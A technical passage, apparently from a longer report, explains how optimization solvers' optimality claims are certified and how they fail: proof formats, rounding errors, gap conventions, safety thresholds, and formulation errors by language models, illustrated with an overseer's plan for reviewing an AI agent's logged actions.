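Every plan falls into one of these groups, so no plan covers more than 220. The plan {B, C} covers 220, so it is optimal. The solver relaxed five problems to prove this, but only the last three are needed for the witness.

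### Three proof formats

Real searches produce too many branches to check by hand, so solvers write their arguments to a file in a fixed format. Researchers call this proof logging.

DRAT is a proof format for SAT solvers, which decide whether some setting of yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions. A DRAT proof that no setting works adds conditions to the list one at a time until it reaches one that nothing can satisfy. For most additions, the checker assumes the new condition is false, works out the values this forces on other variables, and accepts the condition if they lead to a contradiction. This test is called reverse unit propagation. The checker also accepts some conditions that don't follow from the earlier ones, provided that adding them cannot make a solvable list unsolvable. According to *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (Vandesande, Coll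 and Bogaerts, 2025), the main tracks of the annual SAT competition have required proof logging for several years. DRAT has no way to state an objective, so a user who wants to prove that 220 is optimal has to ask the solver for a plan worth more than 220 and get a proof that none exists.

VeriPB handles pseudo-Boolean problems, which, like the review problem, consist of linear inequalities over yes-or-no variables. A proof may add inequalities, multiply them by positive numbers, or divide them and round to whole numbers. Once the proof file contains a feasible solution, the proof may also assume that a strictly better one exists. If that assumption leads to a contradiction, the solution is optimal.

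The review problem has a short proof of this kind. After recording {B, C}, assume a plan worth at least 221:

$$60x_A + 100x_B + 120x_C \ge 221.$$

Divide by 20 and round the right-hand side up, since the left-hand side is now a whole number:

$$3x_A + 5x_B + 6x_C \ge 12.$$

The time limit divided by 10 is $x_A + 2x_B + 3x_C \le 5$. Subtracting twice this from the previous line leaves

$$x_A + x_B \ge 2.$$

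The plan must therefore include both A and B. These take 30 minutes, so C no longer fits. The left-hand side of the second inequality is then only 3 + 5 = 8, but the inequality requires 12, so no plan beats 220.

This proof needs no branches, because rounding uses the fact that every total is a multiple of 20. Rounding also works on the log of sixty identical actions, where plain branching failed. Proof length depends heavily on which rules the format allows.

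VeriPB proofs can also certify path searches. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) adapts A* to write them. The certificate describes a set of pairs, each with a situation and a cost at which the agent might reach it. It proves that the starting situation at cost 0 is in the set, that no action leads out of the set, and that the set contains no goal at less than the claimed optimal cost. The proof must also justify the heuristic's estimates, so no valid certificate exists for the wrong answer A* gave when someone overestimated the robot's remaining cost through X.

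VIPR covers mixed-integer programs, including those with variables that can take fractional values. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy introduced it in *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016). A VIPR proof is a list of statements that a checker verifies one by one, using rules kept few and simple so that others could write their own checkers. One rule combines inequalities, which covers the argument with prices. Adding 4 times the time limit, 20 times "A at most once" and 20 times "B at most once" shows that no plan covers more than 240. Another rule allows rounding. For branching, a proof may derive one bound assuming that C is out and another assuming that C is in, then keep whatever holds in both cases.

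A VIPR file can also give a range for the optimum, which is useful when a solver is stopped early. Someone who stopped the review search at its fourth step, after it had found {A, C} and proved an upper bound of 230, could certify that the optimum is between 180 and 230.

### Rounding error and SCIP's exact mode

Nearly all solvers for mixed-integer programs use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. The rounding errors can accumulate, so solvers treat small violations of a constraint as zero. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues explain in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) that such a solver cannot guarantee results free of accumulated rounding error, however carefully its developers handle the numbers.

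Small violations can have large effects if a formulation multiplies a yes-or-no variable by a large number. Suppose a constraint permits up to 1,000,000 units when the variable is 1 and none when it is 0. A solver that accepts 0.000001 as 0 will still permit one unit.

Version 10.0 of the open-source solver SCIP, released in November 2025, has an exact mode that uses no tolerances. It reads the input as exact fractions. Doing all the arithmetic in fractions would be very slow, so for most relaxations it uses fast floating-point arithmetic that always rounds in the safe direction. This works because an imprecise price still gives a valid bound. If a solver computes a price of 3.99 instead of 4 for the review problem, the formula above gives 240.1, which is slightly loose but valid. SCIP solves a relaxation exactly if the faster methods fail, and in some other cases, such as when a bound is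 close to the incumbent's value. To get exactly feasible solutions, it rounds the whole-number variables of an approximate solution, fixes them, and recomputes the remaining variables exactly.

Exact arithmetic doesn't protect against programming errors, and SCIP is too complex to verify formally at present, so it can also write a VIPR certificate. The certificate covers the search but not presolving, the stage that simplifies the problem before the search starts. SCIP does record a check that the final solution is feasible for the original problem, but the proof of the bound applies to the simplified one. If a bug in presolving deleted action C from the review problem, the certificate would correctly prove that 160 is the best value for the simplified problem, and a reader might mistake this for a bound on the original. A separate method can certify presolving, but only for problems with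 yes-or-no variables and whole-number data.

Exact mode is also slow. Hojny and colleagues ran SCIP on a standard benchmark with a limit of two hours and three random seeds per problem. Exact mode finished with a proof of optimality 161 times, and the default mode did so 342 times. On runs that both completed, exact mode took about 7 times as long. Some of the gap comes from features that exact mode doesn't have yet. Without those features, the floating-point version finished 235 times, and exact mode was between 2.6 and 3.6 times slower.

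### How often solvers get it wrong

In *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, Hoen and Gleixner (2024) used exact arithmetic to recheck each decision by the solver SCIP to close a branch. They ran a stripped-down configuration of SCIP on every problem twice, with the variables and constraints in a different order each time. Every decision was correct on 55 of 57 easy problems. On 50 problems that other researchers had picked for their numerical difficulty, every decision was correct for only 25 in one order and 27 in the other.

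Here are some of the wrong results. In each case the goal was to minimize the objective.

| Problem | SCIP's result | Exact result |
|---|---|---|
| dano3_4 | 576.4352247221 | 576.4352247072 |
| ns1866531 | 0 | 10 |
| bernd2 | 11,209.06 | 113,091.47 |
| aim-200 | no feasible solution | 200 |
| alu10_7 | 83 | at least 1,243,230, or no feasible solution |

The number of wrong decisions is a poor predictor of whether the final answer is wrong. On the problem vpm2, SCIP made 39 wrong decisions in one run and 178 in the other, among more than 600,000 closed branches each time, and still returned the correct optimum. On aim-200, a single wrong decision among several thousand led it to report that a solvable problem had no solution. A tighter tolerance fixed some of the errors but also lengthened the search, which gave SCIP more chances to make errors.

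Proof logging has also caught a commercial solver in error. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that uses two programs. One keeps finding constraints that every solution must meet. The other minimizes the objective subject to the constraints found so far, which gives a lower bound on the true optimum. The researchers used a fast solver for most of this optimization and a slower, proof-logging solver to confirm the final bound.

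The proofs exposed nine false claims of optimality by Gurobi, on four problems, and four wrong results from SCIP's exact mode. Such errors seem to be rare, since the test set had 1,786 problems and the method may call the optimizer many times on each. The researchers did not trace the causes. Exact SCIP should be immune to rounding error, which suggests that its wrong results came from bugs. The researchers used a version older than 10.0.

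A user who sees "optimal" in the output cannot tell these cases from correct ones. An answer that is off in the tenth digit is harmless for most commercial uses. The bernd2 and aim-200 cases matter more if the bound is supposed to be evidence of safety, because the output alone does not show how large the error is.

### What checking costs

Pandey (2026), in *The Refutation Gap*, measured how much work it takes to add proofs to results that had none. The task was to find the smallest circuit that computes given outputs using only XOR gates, which combine two bits at a time. Designers of encryption hardware care about this problem. To show that a circuit with $m$ gates is optimal, a SAT solver has to prove that no circuit with $m - 1$ gates works.

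Pandey had 121 such optimality results, all of which initially relied on the solver's answer, without a proof. A simple counting argument proved 10 of them. For the other 111, the solver now produced DRAT proofs, and an independent checker accepted them all. The median proof was 1.1 megabytes, and checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. The largest proof was 301 megabytes and took 440 seconds to check. Four of the slowest cases could not be certified at first because of a time limit in Pandey's own scripts, but all four passed without it.

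The result is reassuring only for small problems, since almost all of the circuits had between six and eight inputs, while practical ones have 32 or 64. For a much-studied component of the encryption standard AES, researchers reduced the circuit from 108 gates in 2001 to 88 in 2026. The only known lower bound is a simple count of 32, so nobody knows whether 88 is close to optimal.

Checking required more computation in the two studies that used VeriPB. Vandesande and colleagues added proof logging to a solver for MaxSAT, the optimization version of SAT.

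| Study | Median extra solving time for logging | Median checking time, relative to solving | Proofs checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | not reported | 1.9 times | 111 of 111 |
| Ihalainen and colleagues | 10.7% | 5.9 times | 712 of 741 |
| Vandesande and colleagues | 19% | 42.9 times | 485 of 695 |

The two VeriPB studies allowed the checker up to ten hours per proof. Vandesande and colleagues consider their checking times too high for practical use, and point to faster checkers under development. Checking is slow partly because solvers often leave out the details of a step and the checker has to work them out again.

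A user of an anytime algorithm can act on the plan at once and check the bound afterwards, which makes slow checking less of a problem. An overseer can start reviewing B and C while the checker runs. If the check fails or runs out of time, the plan is as feasible as before, but an auditor should treat the bound as unproven.

### What still has to be trusted

Checking a proof means relying on the checker instead of the solver, and the checker is much smaller but can also have bugs. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023) forged a VIPR certificate for the problem of maximizing $x_1 + x_2$, where both variables are 0 or 1 and the optimum is therefore 2. The certificate contained a solution worth 1 and a false claim that no solution is worth more, and the standard checker accepted it. Someone could use the same reasoning to present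 the review plan {A, B}, worth 160, as proof that no plan covers more than 160. An established solver is unlikely to write such a file, but a developer who wants to pass an audit might write one deliberately.

One way to guard against errors in a checker is to prove mathematically that the checker is correct, which has been done for checkers of DRAT-style proofs, VeriPB and VIPR. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) points out that even with an unverified checker, an error goes unnoticed only if the solver and the checker both fail on the same case. Accidental bugs are unlikely to coincide in this way if the two programs share no code, but that offers little protection against someone who knows the checker's weakness.

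The checker also takes the problem from a file, and the file may be wrong. In *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018), Eifler, Gleixner and Pulaj warn that VIPR verifies a result only for the problem written in the certificate, which may differ from the intended one because of an implementation error. An auditor should therefore compare that problem with an independent copy of the input. Pandey built several matrices with the wrong structure and noticed only because the resulting gate counts did not match published ones. Checking the proofs could not have revealed this, since they would have been correct for the wrong matrices.

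*PBLean* (2026) closes part of this gap. It imports VeriPB proofs into Lean, a system for computer-checked mathematics, along with a proof that the inequalities correctly express the original problem, so the final theorem is about that problem. PBLean runs its checker as compiled code to save time, so its users also have to trust the compiler.

The remaining weak point is any step outside the proof, such as SCIP's presolving. This matters more now that AI agents rewrite optimization problems to make them easier to solve. If an agent accidentally drops a constraint, for example, the solver may finish sooner and report a better value, so the mistake can look like a success.

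Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RPX*, built a checker for such rewritten problems. It accepts a new version only with a proof that every feasible solution of either version can be converted into a feasible solution of the other that is at least as good. This guarantees that both versions have the same optimal value. For example, an agent could replace the sixty identical actions in the log with one variable for the number of actions to review. Counting the actions in a plan gives a solution of the new version, and picking that many actions from the log converts it back. Neither conversion changes the harm covered.

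Bai and colleagues tested RPX on 240 benchmark problems that an AI agent had rewritten. RPX certified all 240, with a median checking time of 0.3 seconds, and in a separate test it rejected all 12,544 certificates known to be invalid. But RPX compares one formal problem with another, so it cannot detect an error already in the original, such as an action missing from the overseer's log.

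## Comparing an optimality gap with a safety threshold

The plan {B, C} is provably the best plan for a 50-minute review, but it leaves action A, with 60 points of estimated harm, unreviewed. The proof of optimality only compares the plan with other plans, so it cannot show whether leaving A unreviewed is acceptable. To judge safety, someone has to compare the plan with a threshold, the largest amount of risk or harm they consider acceptable. They have to set the threshold independently of the search, because anyone who sets it after seeing the solver's plan can choose one that the plan meets.

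### Accept, reject or keep searching

The comparison is easier if we count the harm that a plan misses. The three actions add up to 280 points, so a plan that covers 220 leaves 60 unreviewed. Minimizing unreviewed harm is the same problem as maximizing reviewed harm, except that the incumbent now gives the upper value and the proven bound gives the lower one. Let $U$ be the incumbent's unreviewed harm, $L$ the proven bound, and $r^*$ the smallest amount that any plan can leave unreviewed. Then

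$$L \le r^* \le U.$$

For a threshold $T$, there are three cases:

- If $U \le T$, the incumbent is acceptable, whatever the gap.
- If $L > T$, every plan leaves at least $L$ unreviewed, so no plan in the model is acceptable.
- If $L \le T < U$, the incumbent is unacceptable, but an acceptable plan may exist, so the search should continue.

The gap, $U - L$, does not appear in any of these conditions. A completed search always ends in one of the first two cases, because $L$ and $U$ are then equal and $T$ cannot lie between them.

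After the solver's first relaxation, the incumbent {A, B} covered 160 points and the bound was 240, so $U = 120$ and $L = 40$. At the end, both were 60. Here are the results for four thresholds:

| Threshold | After the first relaxation | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | accept {A, B} | accept {B, C} |
| 80 | keep searching | accept {B, C} |
| 50 | keep searching | no acceptable plan |
| 30 | no acceptable plan | no acceptable plan |

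With a threshold of 130, the overseer can immediately start reviewing A and B, despite the wide gap. With a threshold of 30, a single relaxation proves that 50 minutes is not enough, and the overseer can ask for more time or pause the agent. With a threshold of 50, the search closes the gap to 0%, but the plan still fails.

If time runs out in the third case, the overseer has a plan that exceeds the threshold. A better search might have found an acceptable one, but the overseer still needs the same fallback as in the second case.

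An auditor can accept a plan by checking only the plan itself. The bound matters for the claim that no acceptable plan exists, so a certificate is most useful there.

Users can set a solver to stop based on these cases instead of the gap. Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* describes two settings for this. BestObjStop ends the search once the incumbent is at least as good as a given value, and BestBdStop ends it once the proven bound is. Setting the first to $T$ and the second slightly above $T$ covers the first two cases. Gurobi's *Using BestBdStop on model* explains that proving an objective never falls below some value doesn't require finding the optimum. But both settings end the run with the same status code, so a program that reads only the code can't determine whether the plan is acceptable or no acceptable plan exists.

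### What the percentage is a percentage of

Solvers define the percentage gap differently. Gurobi divides by the incumbent's value, as does CPLEX, another commercial solver, according to IBM's *CPXXgetmiprelgap and CPXgetmiprelgap*. According to its documentation, SCIP divides by the smaller of the incumbent and the bound, and sets the gap to infinity if they have opposite signs. A reply in *Weird result in GAP with negative best objective values*, a Gurobi support forum thread, calls the definition "somewhat subjective" and adds that GAMS divides by the larger of the incumbent and the bound.

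After the first relaxation of the review problem, the gap is 80 points under every convention. As a percentage, it looks like this:

| Software | Counting reviewed harm (160 found, at most 240 possible) | Counting unreviewed harm (120 found, at least 40 necessary) |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, CPLEX | 50% | 67% |
| GAMS | 33% | 67% |
| SCIP | 50% | 200% |

In Gurobi's *Difference in relative gap calculation*, a user reports two different relative gaps from a single run. GAMS had called Gurobi to solve the problem, and each program calculated the gap with its own formula.

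Even when the gap formula is fixed, a user can change the relative gap by adding a constant to the objective. The blog Yet Another Math Programming Consultant (2018) describes a minimization run in CPLEX with an incumbent of 300 and a bound of −120, which makes the gap 140%. Adding 1,000 to the objective changes these values to 1,300 and 880 and reduces the gap to 32%, although the plan is the same and the bound is no tighter. The blogger concludes that the relative gap isn't very useful in isolation.

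Counting unreviewed instead of reviewed harm has a similar effect, which can be much larger on a longer log. Suppose a log contains 10,000 points of harm, the incumbent covers 9,500, and no plan can cover more than 9,900. By Gurobi's formula, the gap is 4.2%. If we count unreviewed harm instead, the incumbent leaves 500 points unreviewed when 100 might have been possible, so the gap is 80%. A developer could truthfully report that the plan is "within 5% of the best possible" even though it may miss five times as much harm as necessary. The three-case rule avoids this problem if $U$, $L$ and $T$ all use the same scale.

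### Bounds that are valid but uninformative

Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is true but excludes nothing that anyone considered possible. For example, "No plan leaves less than zero harm unreviewed" is valid but useless. Li and Hai (2026) report an extreme example in *CASP*. They studied ways to shrink a problem before solving it, using only deletions that a checker can verify.

One of their rules is for covering items with sets, as in the earlier greedy example, but at the lowest total cost. A solver first solves the relaxation, which may use fractions of sets. Suppose no item belongs to more than $f$ sets. The fractions of the sets containing an item must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is $1/f$ or more. The solver can therefore delete every set with a fraction below $1/f$ and still cover every item. The remaining sets cost at most $f$ times the relaxation's value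 in total, and this value is no higher than the true optimum, so the best cover among them costs at most $f$ times the optimum.

On seven benchmark problems with a guaranteed factor of 30, the resulting covers had costs 0.18% to 2.48% above the optimum. On rail507, a much larger problem with 63,009 sets, the guaranteed factor $f$ was 7,753. The rule deleted 99.5% of the sets, and the solver then found a cover with a cost of 176. This is 1.15% above the optimum of 174, but a cost of about 1.35 million would also have satisfied the guarantee.

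Li and Hai knew the real loss only because SCIP had also solved the full problem, which took 530 seconds instead of less than 20. A user who had solved only the smaller problem could not have inferred a loss of "about 1%" from the certificate. The relaxation's value is better evidence because it is a lower bound for this particular problem. Dividing 176 by it gives a factor that cannot be worse than 7,753 and is usually far better. A certificate may therefore be vacuous only because someone reported the wrong bound.

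In the three-case rule, a loose $L$ can keep the search undecided for longer than necessary, but it cannot make an unacceptable plan look acceptable, because accepting a plan doesn't depend on $L$. A worst-case factor is more of a problem if a developer uses it to predict the harm of plans that the solver hasn't produced yet, because a factor of 7,753 would be compatible with almost any amount of harm.

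A checker can also be reliable and contribute almost nothing. Li and Hai trained a model on easy knapsack problems to predict which items the solver could leave out, then tested it on harder types. Deleting items without checking the predictions gave suboptimal solutions on 47 of 48 problems and lost up to 26.2% of the value. The checker prevented these losses, but it accepted only 3.8% of the predictions on one type of problem and none on the other, so the solver still had to do nearly all the work.

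### Nearly equal values, different behaviour

Suppose one review plan leaves a single action with a harm score of 60 unreviewed, and another leaves sixty actions with a score of 1 each. Both plans have the same objective value, so the solver may return either. But even if every harm score is correct, the single action might be the deletion of a backup, and the sixty might be typing errors. An optimality gap allows even more variety, since the solver may return any plan within the gap.

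Machine learning has a name for this. Suppose $\rho(m)$ is a model's error on the training data and $\rho^*$ is the smallest error that any model of the same type achieves. The Rashomon set for a tolerance $r$ contains every model $m$ with

$$\rho(m) \le \rho^* + r.$$

The models in this set fit the data almost equally well but can disagree about individual cases. Bonasera and Pisinger (2026), in *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization*, studied how these disagreements affect decisions. Their main test used records of chicken demand at a Stuttgart restaurant, which had to decide how much to order each day. Ordering too much or too little has a cost.

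A decision tree groups a new day with similar past days, and the restaurant orders an amount that would have worked well on those days. Another tree with nearly the same error may group the new day with different past days. Bonasera and Pisinger set a target for the average cost and looked for an order that meets it for every tree in a Rashomon set, making the set as large as possible.

For 8 June 2015, the optimal tree led to an order of 32. The order that met the target for the largest set of trees was 36.2. It did so for every tree with an error less than about 16% above the minimum, and these trees placed the day in 26,939 different groups. At 16%, another group became possible for which even the best order had an average cost of 18.40, above the target of 18.07. This is a case of $L > T$, so no order could meet the target for that group.

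By the study's figures, the order of 32 first missed the target for a tree with an error about 13% above the minimum. A solver that had closed the gap to 0.01% could not have returned that tree, but a solver stopped at a gap of 15% could have. Over 153 test days, the more robust orders had almost the same average cost as the optimal tree's orders (13.8 against 13.9), but their average cost on the worst tenth of days was lower (51.3 against 55.9).

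If a difference between solutions matters for safety, the formulation has to include it. The restaurant study did this by requiring every tree in the set to meet the cost target, instead of relying on the tree with the lowest error to meet it.

### Hard constraints and penalties

A formulation can include a safety requirement as a constraint or as part of the objective. Suppose a rule requires the overseer to review action A because A changed the access rights to a server. Written as a hard constraint, the rule is $x_A = 1$. The best plan is then {A, C}, which covers 180 points.

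Alternatively, the developer can subtract a penalty $p$ from any plan that leaves A out. The plan {B, C} is then worth $220 - p$, and {A, C} is still worth 180. If the penalty is 30, the solver returns {B, C} with a gap of 0%. This plan is optimal but breaks the rule, because leaving A out adds 40 points and the penalty subtracts only 30.

A penalty of 50 is enough to make {A, C} optimal. But {B, C} is now worth 170, only 10 points less, so a user who accepts a gap of 10 points may still get the plan that breaks the rule. To exclude this for any accepted gap $g$, the penalty has to satisfy

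$$p > 40 + g.$$

The 40 comes from this log. On another log, breaking the rule might gain 400 points, and nobody knows the figure before solving the problem.

Choosing an enormous penalty creates other difficulties. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* advises keeping such multipliers as small as possible, because a wide range of numbers in the objective makes it harder for the solver to reach its accuracy targets. An enormous penalty can also make the relative gap misleadingly small. Suppose the formulation minimizes unreviewed harm and adds 1,000,000 points for breaking a rule that no plan can satisfy, perhaps because one action would take two hours to review. After the first relaxation, the incumbent, {A, B}, has a value of 1,000,120 and the bound is 1,000,040. The relative gap is 0.008%, which is below Gurobi's default limit of 0.01%, so Gurobi would report {A, B} as optimal, even though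 it leaves twice as much harm unreviewed among A, B and C as {B, C} does.

Hard constraints have a disadvantage too. If no plan satisfies them all, the solver returns no plan, and an overseer with 50 minutes may prefer a plan that breaks one rule to no plan at all. As a compromise, Gurobi lets users rank the objectives, so that the solver first minimizes rule violations, then minimizes unreviewed harm among the plans with the fewest violations.

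The threshold can also be a hard constraint. The solver could look for the plan that takes the fewest minutes while leaving at most 130 points of unreviewed harm, which is {A, B} at 30 minutes. Every feasible plan then meets the threshold, and the gap measures only how much of the overseer's time the plan might waste. Stopping the solver early is therefore much less worrying than when the gap is in units of harm.

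### How hard is a hard constraint?

Floating-point solvers apply the same tolerances to safety constraints as to any others. By default, Gurobi accepts a constraint violation of up to $10^{-6}$ and accepts an integer variable whose value is within $10^{-5}$ of a whole number. The tolerances are absolute, so their effect depends on the units. If a safety rule limits the probability of a serious failure to $10^{-7}$ per hour, the solver can accept a plan with a probability of $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$, which is eleven times the limit. If the developer instead expresses the rule as 100 failures per billion hours, the same tolerance is negligible.

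Small violations can also add up. *Tolerances and numerical issues*, a page in the documentation for the optimization modeling package JuMP, describes a minimization problem with 8,192 nonnegative variables. The solver SCS reported that it had solved the problem with an objective value of 0.000035, but the true minimum is 0.8479. No constraint was violated by more than about 0.00005, but 8,086 of the variables were slightly negative, and together they caused the error. A stricter tolerance gave the right answer. If the objective had been a risk with a threshold of 0.1, the overseer would have accepted the plan on the basis of $U = 0.000035$, although every plan that satisfied the constraints exactly would have exceeded the threshold.

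Close to the threshold, whether a solver reports a problem as feasible can depend on its settings. Gurobi describes a "gray zone" of solutions that violate a constraint slightly but still pass, and says a solver may therefore report the same problem as feasible in one run and infeasible in another. Gurobi can also return a solution whose violation exceeds the solver's own tolerance, with only a warning in the log.

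The errors are usually easy to find afterwards. JuMP has a function that lists how far a solution violates each constraint. Its documentation suggests rounding the whole-number variables and solving again for the rest, much as SCIP's exact mode does. A developer can also give the solver a slightly stricter limit than $T$, then recompute the harm from the final plan and compare it with $T$ itself.

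## When the solver is given the wrong problem

Suppose someone enters action C's review time as 3 minutes instead of 30. The solver then calculates that all three actions take 33 minutes, which fits within the 50 available. It returns {A, B, C}, which covers all 280 points of estimated harm, and reports a gap of 0%. A proof checker accepts the certificate because the proof is correct for the problem in the file. The plan appears to leave nothing unreviewed, so it passes any threshold. But it actually takes 60 minutes, so an overseer who works in alphabetical order would run out of time 20 minutes into C, the action with the highest estimated harm.

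An auditor can catch this mistake by adding up the plan's minutes using the log instead of the solver's input. The opposite mistake is harder to catch. If someone enters 300 minutes for C, it no longer fits, and the solver returns {A, B}, worth 160, again with a gap of 0%. This plan does fit within 50 minutes, so the auditor's sum doesn't reveal the error. But the bound is false, because {B, C} also fits and is worth 220.

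More generally, a mistake in the constraints that only adds options makes the formulation a relaxation of the real problem. The bound is still valid (no plan covers more than 280), but the overseer may be unable to carry out the plan. If a mistake only removes options, the plan is still feasible, but the bound can be false. Recomputing a plan's minutes and harm from the original data therefore reveals an unworkable plan, but not a false bound.

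### Types of formulation error

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) sorts formulation errors into 83 types, by whether they affect the objective, the variables, the constraints or the solver code. Here are five of them in the review problem. The solver reports a 0% gap each time.

| Error | In the review problem | Solver's optimum | Problem with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | The review must take at least 50 minutes, instead of at most 50 | {A, B, C}, 280 | Takes 60 minutes |
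| Missing constraint | No time limit | {A, B, C}, 280 | Takes 60 minutes |
| Misbound coefficient (a number attached to the wrong item) | B's and C's minutes swapped | {B, C}, 220 | None |
| Hard rule softened into a preference | Reviewing A is mandatory, but leaving it out costs only 30 points | {B, C}, 190 | Breaks the rule |
| Whole choice treated as divisible | Partial reviews count | A, B and two thirds of C, 240 | Leaves C unfinished |

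The swapped minutes do no harm here because B and C take 50 minutes together either way. If the overseer had only 30 minutes, the solver would use the same formulation to choose A and C, which really take 40. Comparing the solver's optimum with a known correct answer would therefore miss the error on this log, but the error could still produce a bad plan on another.

Most benchmarks grade formulations by this comparison. To see what it misses, Li and colleagues had experts check 6,292 formulations that 13 language models had written for 484 problems. For some of the models, up to 31.1% of the outputs with the right optimal value still contained an error. The most common errors were in the variables (1,126 cases), such as allowing fractions of something that comes only in whole units. The experts also found 675 outputs whose code didn't match the written mathematics, 571 with errors in the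 constraints, and 92 with errors in the objective.

### How often language models make these errors

In *ReLoop* (February 2026), Lian, Sun and colleagues tested language models on harder problems. They wrote 190 retail problems in which a shop must decide what to order and when, over several weeks. A typical problem has 10 to 30 constraints that affect one another. For example, a short shelf life limits how much stock is useful, which can conflict with a long delivery time. The language model had to turn a written description of each problem into code for Gurobi.

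| Language model | Code returned a feasible solution | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with ReLoop | 97.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 22.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with ReLoop | 100.0% | 31.1% |

For most problems, a formulation counted as "correct" if its optimal value was within 0.01% of the reference value. A wrong formulation can also meet this test, so the true share of correct formulations could be lower still. DeepSeek's score of 0.5% represents one problem out of 190. Small numerical differences explain little of this low score, since it rises only to 3.7% with a tolerance of 1%.

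Lian and colleagues warn against forgetting to state that the shop starts with no old stock. Without that constraint, the solution can include any amount of free starting stock, and the total cost falls to almost zero. The solver reports this solution as optimal, which is correct for the formulation it received.

ReLoop, a correction system, prompts the language model to list the variables and constraints, then write the mathematics, then write the code, and finally compare the code with the description. For Claude Opus 4.6, this prompt produced the whole improvement from 22.6% to 31.1%. ReLoop also repairs code that crashes and tests the result by changing its inputs, but these steps only helped more programs run.

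Error rates depend on the problem. Without ReLoop, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.4% on a set of textbook-style problems and 66.0% on IndustryOR, a set drawn from industry. The reference answers are also imperfect. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) checked NL4OPT, a popular set of short word problems, and found that the published answers to 18 of 207 problems did not match the benchmark's own reference formulations.

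Both models in the table date from around the start of 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. In July, Li and Hai gave the newer DeepSeek-V4-flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B eight attempts at each NL4OPT problem. DeepSeek-V4-flash found the right value at least once on 87.7% of problems, and Qwen2.5-7B on 50.6%. Long problems may remain difficult even for strong models. In *OR-LLM-Bench*, Gao, Ge and colleagues found a length beyond which frontier models abruptly stop keeping variables and constraints consistent. These results don't establish how often the best current models are wrong on problems with dozens of interacting constraints.

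Asking a language model to check its own work helps less with errors in the formulation than with errors in the code. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts one model's failures on IndustryOR into code that failed or had no feasible solution, and code that returned an answer to the wrong problem. The second kind was more common. Three rounds of self-review fixed 66.7% of the first kind but only 21.4% of the second. This makes sense because a wrong formulation can return an answer without the error message that a crash produces.

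### Testing how the optimum responds to changed inputs

Someone who doesn't know the correct answer can still change an input and check whether the optimum changes as expected. ReLoop makes extreme changes. To test whether a formulation includes the time limit, for instance, it would cut the limit to a thousandth of its value. The correct formulation's optimum falls from 220 to 0, while a formulation without the limit still returns 280. ReLoop flags a constraint as probably missing if the optimum changes by less than 5%.

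This test can also flag correct formulations. Suppose the review problem has a second limit of 5,000 actions per session. A thousandth of that is 5, which still allows all three actions. The optimum therefore doesn't change, and ReLoop flags a constraint that is present and correct. Li and Hai prove that no threshold avoids such false alarms unless the tester never flags anything.

Their alternative is a set of tests that every correct formulation must pass. Each number in a problem has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, and the role limits how the optimum can respond. For example, raising a capacity can never make the optimum worse. To prove this for the time limit, let $F(b)$ be the set of plans that fit within $b$ minutes. If $b' \ge b$, every plan in $F(b)$ is also in $F(b')$, and therefore

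$$\max_{x \in F(b')} \text{harm}(x) \;\ge\; \max_{x \in F(b)} \text{harm}(x),$$

where $\text{harm}(x)$ is the harm that plan $x$ covers. The proof doesn't require knowing either optimum.

The formulation with the constraint in the wrong direction requires at least 50 minutes of review and has an optimum of 280. If the tester doubles the 50 to 100, the problem becomes infeasible because no plan is long enough. Allowing more time should never make a solvable problem unsolvable, so the formulation must be wrong. Raising the 50 to only 55 would not reveal the error, because the plan with all three actions takes 60 minutes and still meets the requirement.

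A formulation with no time limit passes this test, because its optimum stays at 280 and the inequality allows that. To catch a missing constraint, the tester needs a more extreme change, such as setting the time limit to zero when the overseer has to review A. No plan is then feasible, but the solver still returns one if the formulation lacks the limit. The tester first solves a trusted reference formulation with the same change to confirm that "infeasible" is the right answer.

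Li and Hai's tests flagged none of 326 reference formulations from NL4OPT, while their version of ReLoop's tester flagged 54.9% of them. They then inserted single errors into these formulations. The right-hand column below gives the detection rate when the tests have no reference formulation.

| Inserted error | Detected with a reference | Detected without |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction of a constraint | 73.3% | 49.6% |
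| Missing constraint | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Limits of two constraints swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| Missing term in the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Maximizing instead of minimizing, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| One number scaled by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% |

The first five rows are "core errors", and the tests together detected 56.1% of them when they had a reference. A user who asks a language model for a formulation usually has no reference, so the right-hand column is more realistic. The zero for missing constraints is the most worrying figure, because leaving out a safety rule is an error of this type.

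#### Errors that the tests cannot detect

The mistake from the start of this section is one of the blind spots. Suppose the formulation always uses a tenth of C's listed time, perhaps because someone confused two units. If the correct optimum is $v(t)$ when C takes $t$ minutes, the faulty formulation returns $v(t/10)$. Neither value rises as $t$ increases, so changing C's time does not reveal the mistake. If the tester changes any other number, the faulty formulation responds exactly as a correct one would for a log in which C takes 3 minutes. It therefore passes all of the tester's tests that change a single number.

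Swapping all the data of two actions can expose the error. In a correct formulation, this only renames the actions, so the optimum stays the same. If we swap A and C, action A takes 30 minutes and is worth 120, while C is worth 60 and takes 10 minutes, but only 1 in the faulty formulation. The faulty total for all three actions is then 51 minutes, one over the limit, so the optimum drops from 280 to 220. Swapping B and C would not expose the error, because the faulty total would be 42 minutes and all three actions would still fit.

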